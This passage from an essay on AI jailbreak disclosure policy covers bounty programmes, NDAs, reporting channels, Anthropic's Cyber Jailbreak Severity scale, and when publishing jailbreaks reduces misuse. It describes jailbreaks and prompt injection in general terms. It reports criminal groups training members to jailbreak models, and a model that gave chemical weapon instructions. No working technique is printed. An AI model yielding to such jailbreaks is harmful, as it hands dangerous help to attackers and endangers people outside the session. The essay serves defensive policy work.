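with each part running from 0 to 100. The high-risk band starts at 67. A secret jailbreak with the maximum scores for harm and sophistication, but no community adoption, would get only 66. The score therefore can't identify the attacks that a careful criminal would keep private.

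Some evidence suggests that organised groups now teach jailbreaking. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram was training members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals had used jailbreaks. An operator that watches only public forums would probably miss this kind of training.

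### What AI companies pay for

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute welcomed the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic launched for jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The two agencies thought the programmes could help the way vulnerability reporting helps ordinary software. Most of the industry offered nothing similar.

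Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. Among the policies that mentioned each type of attack, 9 of 10 accepted reports of model extraction (stealing a model or its workings), 10 of 14 accepted reports of prompt injection, and only 3 of 11 accepted reports of jailbreaks.

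The companies gave several reasons for these exclusions. Google argued in its policy that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks fully might be infeasible. Meta excluded results that testers couldn't reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excluded some problems because it couldn't fix them directly. Google's first reason makes sense for a joke or an insult, which only the user sees, but makes little sense for weapon instructions, which put people outside the session at risk. The policies mostly protect the companies and their customers, and leave out harm to everyone else.

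The main programmes that do accept jailbreaks are narrow, and their terms vary.

| Programme | Reward | What it covers | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Up to $35,000 | New universal jailbreaks that get detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions | Nothing about the jailbreak without consent, even after a repair |
| OpenAI, biology | $50,000, with smaller awards for partial success | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a fixed biosafety challenge | Nothing, under the terms for GPT-5.5 |
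| Anthropic, hacking | None | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for hacking | The finding, once the finder and Anthropic have agreed on timing |

Rewards have risen quickly. Anthropic's earlier bounty offered up to $15,000, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists a higher reward. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and made its programme permanent (OpenAI, 2026).

These sums appeal mainly to experts. In Anthropic's public contest of February 2025, participants spent about 3,700 hours and won $55,000 in total, or roughly $15 an hour. An expert who could break a model in seven hours, as Davies's team once did, would earn more than $7,000 an hour from a $50,000 prize. Such prizes help an operator learn what the best attackers can do, but they give a curious amateur little reason to report something odd.

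OpenAI also runs a broader bounty for safety problems, which requires an attack to work at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this bar is far too high. The programme had rewarded only six reports when the essay appeared, and recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. According to the essay, OpenAI's systems were probably already fairly robust, though few people may have known about the programme. The objection to the 50% rule holds either way, since an attacker can repeat an attack that works one time in ten.

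### The price of signing

Both biology programmes require a *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA), a contract that forbids finders to discuss the work. Anthropic lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they take part, but not what they found. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA.

Some secrecy is justified, because anyone who reads a working jailbreak can copy it. But a permanent NDA denies hobbyists the credit many want. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking "Why would anyone ever sign an NDA for the privilege" of telling an organisation about its faults, especially when it may not pay. They add that the agreements don't make clear whether a finder may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

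By contrast, Anthropic's published policy on HackerOne supports researchers' right to disclose the vulnerabilities they find, as long as they agree on the timing with the company. Its hacking programme for Fable 5 works in much the same way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference from biology, since Anthropic opened the hacking programme after the US government's directive had forced it to withdraw the model. That may be part of it, but companies also have more reason to be cautious with biology, because defenders can't remove people's biological vulnerabilities the way they can repair software after an attack becomes public.

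People who won't sign, or whom a company turns down, have fewer options. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that such a person has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons, though Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks involving biological threats. Their complaint fits SpaceXAI and Google better. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the company's model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. When the two tried Google's reporting buttons, they found no way to describe a method of attack and no promise of a reply.

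They suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, because a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues. They offer no direct evidence that any company ignored a report for this reason, and an overworked safety team would produce the same silence. Both work in organisations that study AI safety, so they would benefit from better reporting channels. Whatever the cause, an outsider can't tell a company that is quietly fixing a problem from one that never read the report, and a finder who hears nothing has more reason to publish.

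### Anthropic's scale for severity

A company that pays for jailbreaks has to decide how severe each one is, and it has an interest in rating them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want companies to publish their grading rules and let finders appeal to an independent expert. The draft scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return is a step towards this, although it covers only hacking. Quartz reports that Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

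| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing that existing tools don't already provide | The model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes much effort and skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
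| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or very easy to find |

The four scores add up to a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic can raise the final level but can't lower it. It might raise the level if a narrow jailbreak reveals one extremely dangerous software flaw, or if nobody can repair the weakness soon.

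Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored highly. A jailbreak used to find the same flaw today is rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the attacker gains much less today.

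However, an old jailbreak can become serious again if it still works on a later model that can find flaws nobody else can, because its capability gain rises. An operator should therefore rescore old jailbreaks whenever it releases a stronger model.

On the discoverability axis, a jailbreak scores zero while a trusted reporter keeps it secret and gets full marks once it is public, so the finder's own choice affects the score. This is sensible for measuring current danger but not for setting rewards, because a finder who reported responsibly would seem to have found something less serious. The zero score also assumes that nobody else knows about the jailbreak. Others may know and keep it secret, as Discord users did with a family of jailbreaks for 109 days.

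### When publishing helps

Ordinary software has well-established rules for disclosure. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, for example, Trail of Bits gives a company 90 days to release a patch and publishes the details 30 days after the patch appears. The deadline puts pressure on the company, and the extra month gives users time to install the patch. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports to every affected company and helped them agree on a publication date.

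This timetable assumes that a definite fix exists. Google doubts that there is one for jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of them when given a few examples. There is some evidence for both views. Anthropic blocked the technique that led to Fable 5's suspension in more than 99% of cases within weeks, but KataGo kept losing to new versions of attacks it had learned to resist. A report can usually get one technique blocked, but it rarely leads to the removal of the weakness that made the technique work.

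Researchers sometimes publish flaws that nobody can repair. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) describes a way to attack older iPhones through code that Apple can't change after making the chip. The team published a working exploit to document the danger and advised owners to move to newer hardware. The security company modzero also allows publication in some cases after seven days without a patch or advisory, so that users can protect themselves.

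Disclosing a prompt injection lets the people at risk protect themselves. A business that learns a web page can trick its AI agent can remove the agent's access to payments that afternoon. But when a jailbreak gets a model to help with a weapon, the possible victims can't do anything with the news. The people best placed to act on the details are the operator, other companies with similar models, and people who want the weapon.

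A rough calculation shows when publishing a jailbreak could still reduce misuse. Count the opportunities for misuse as

people who have the technique × days it keeps working

If 20 people share a secret jailbreak for 109 days, as long as the Discord family took to reach public websites, they have 2,180 person-days of access in total. If somebody posts it, 5,000 people copy it and the operator blocks it two days later, the total is 10,000. If one of the original 20 reports it privately and the operator blocks it in two days, the total is 40. These numbers are invented, apart from the 109 days, and the totals ignore how dangerous each user is. But private reporting gives the lowest total by a wide margin, provided that the operator acts on the report.

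If the operator ignores the report, the finder may have to go public to get the exploit fixed. Announcing that a jailbreak exists, and showing proof to a government tester or another trusted party, creates some of the same pressure without giving attackers the technique. If the exploit can't be fixed, publishing the technique only means more people have it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something similar, in which finders could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed delay, while keeping the full prompts and harmful answers private. Finders could also tell governments and other affected companies straight away. An independent clearing house would grade reports, pass them on and publish how long each company took to respond. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, though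 it depends on companies choosing to cooperate.

Such a clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for many models, which criminals and spies would want to steal. It would need better security than most of the people who send it reports, and probably a rule for deleting prompts once companies have finished testing against them.
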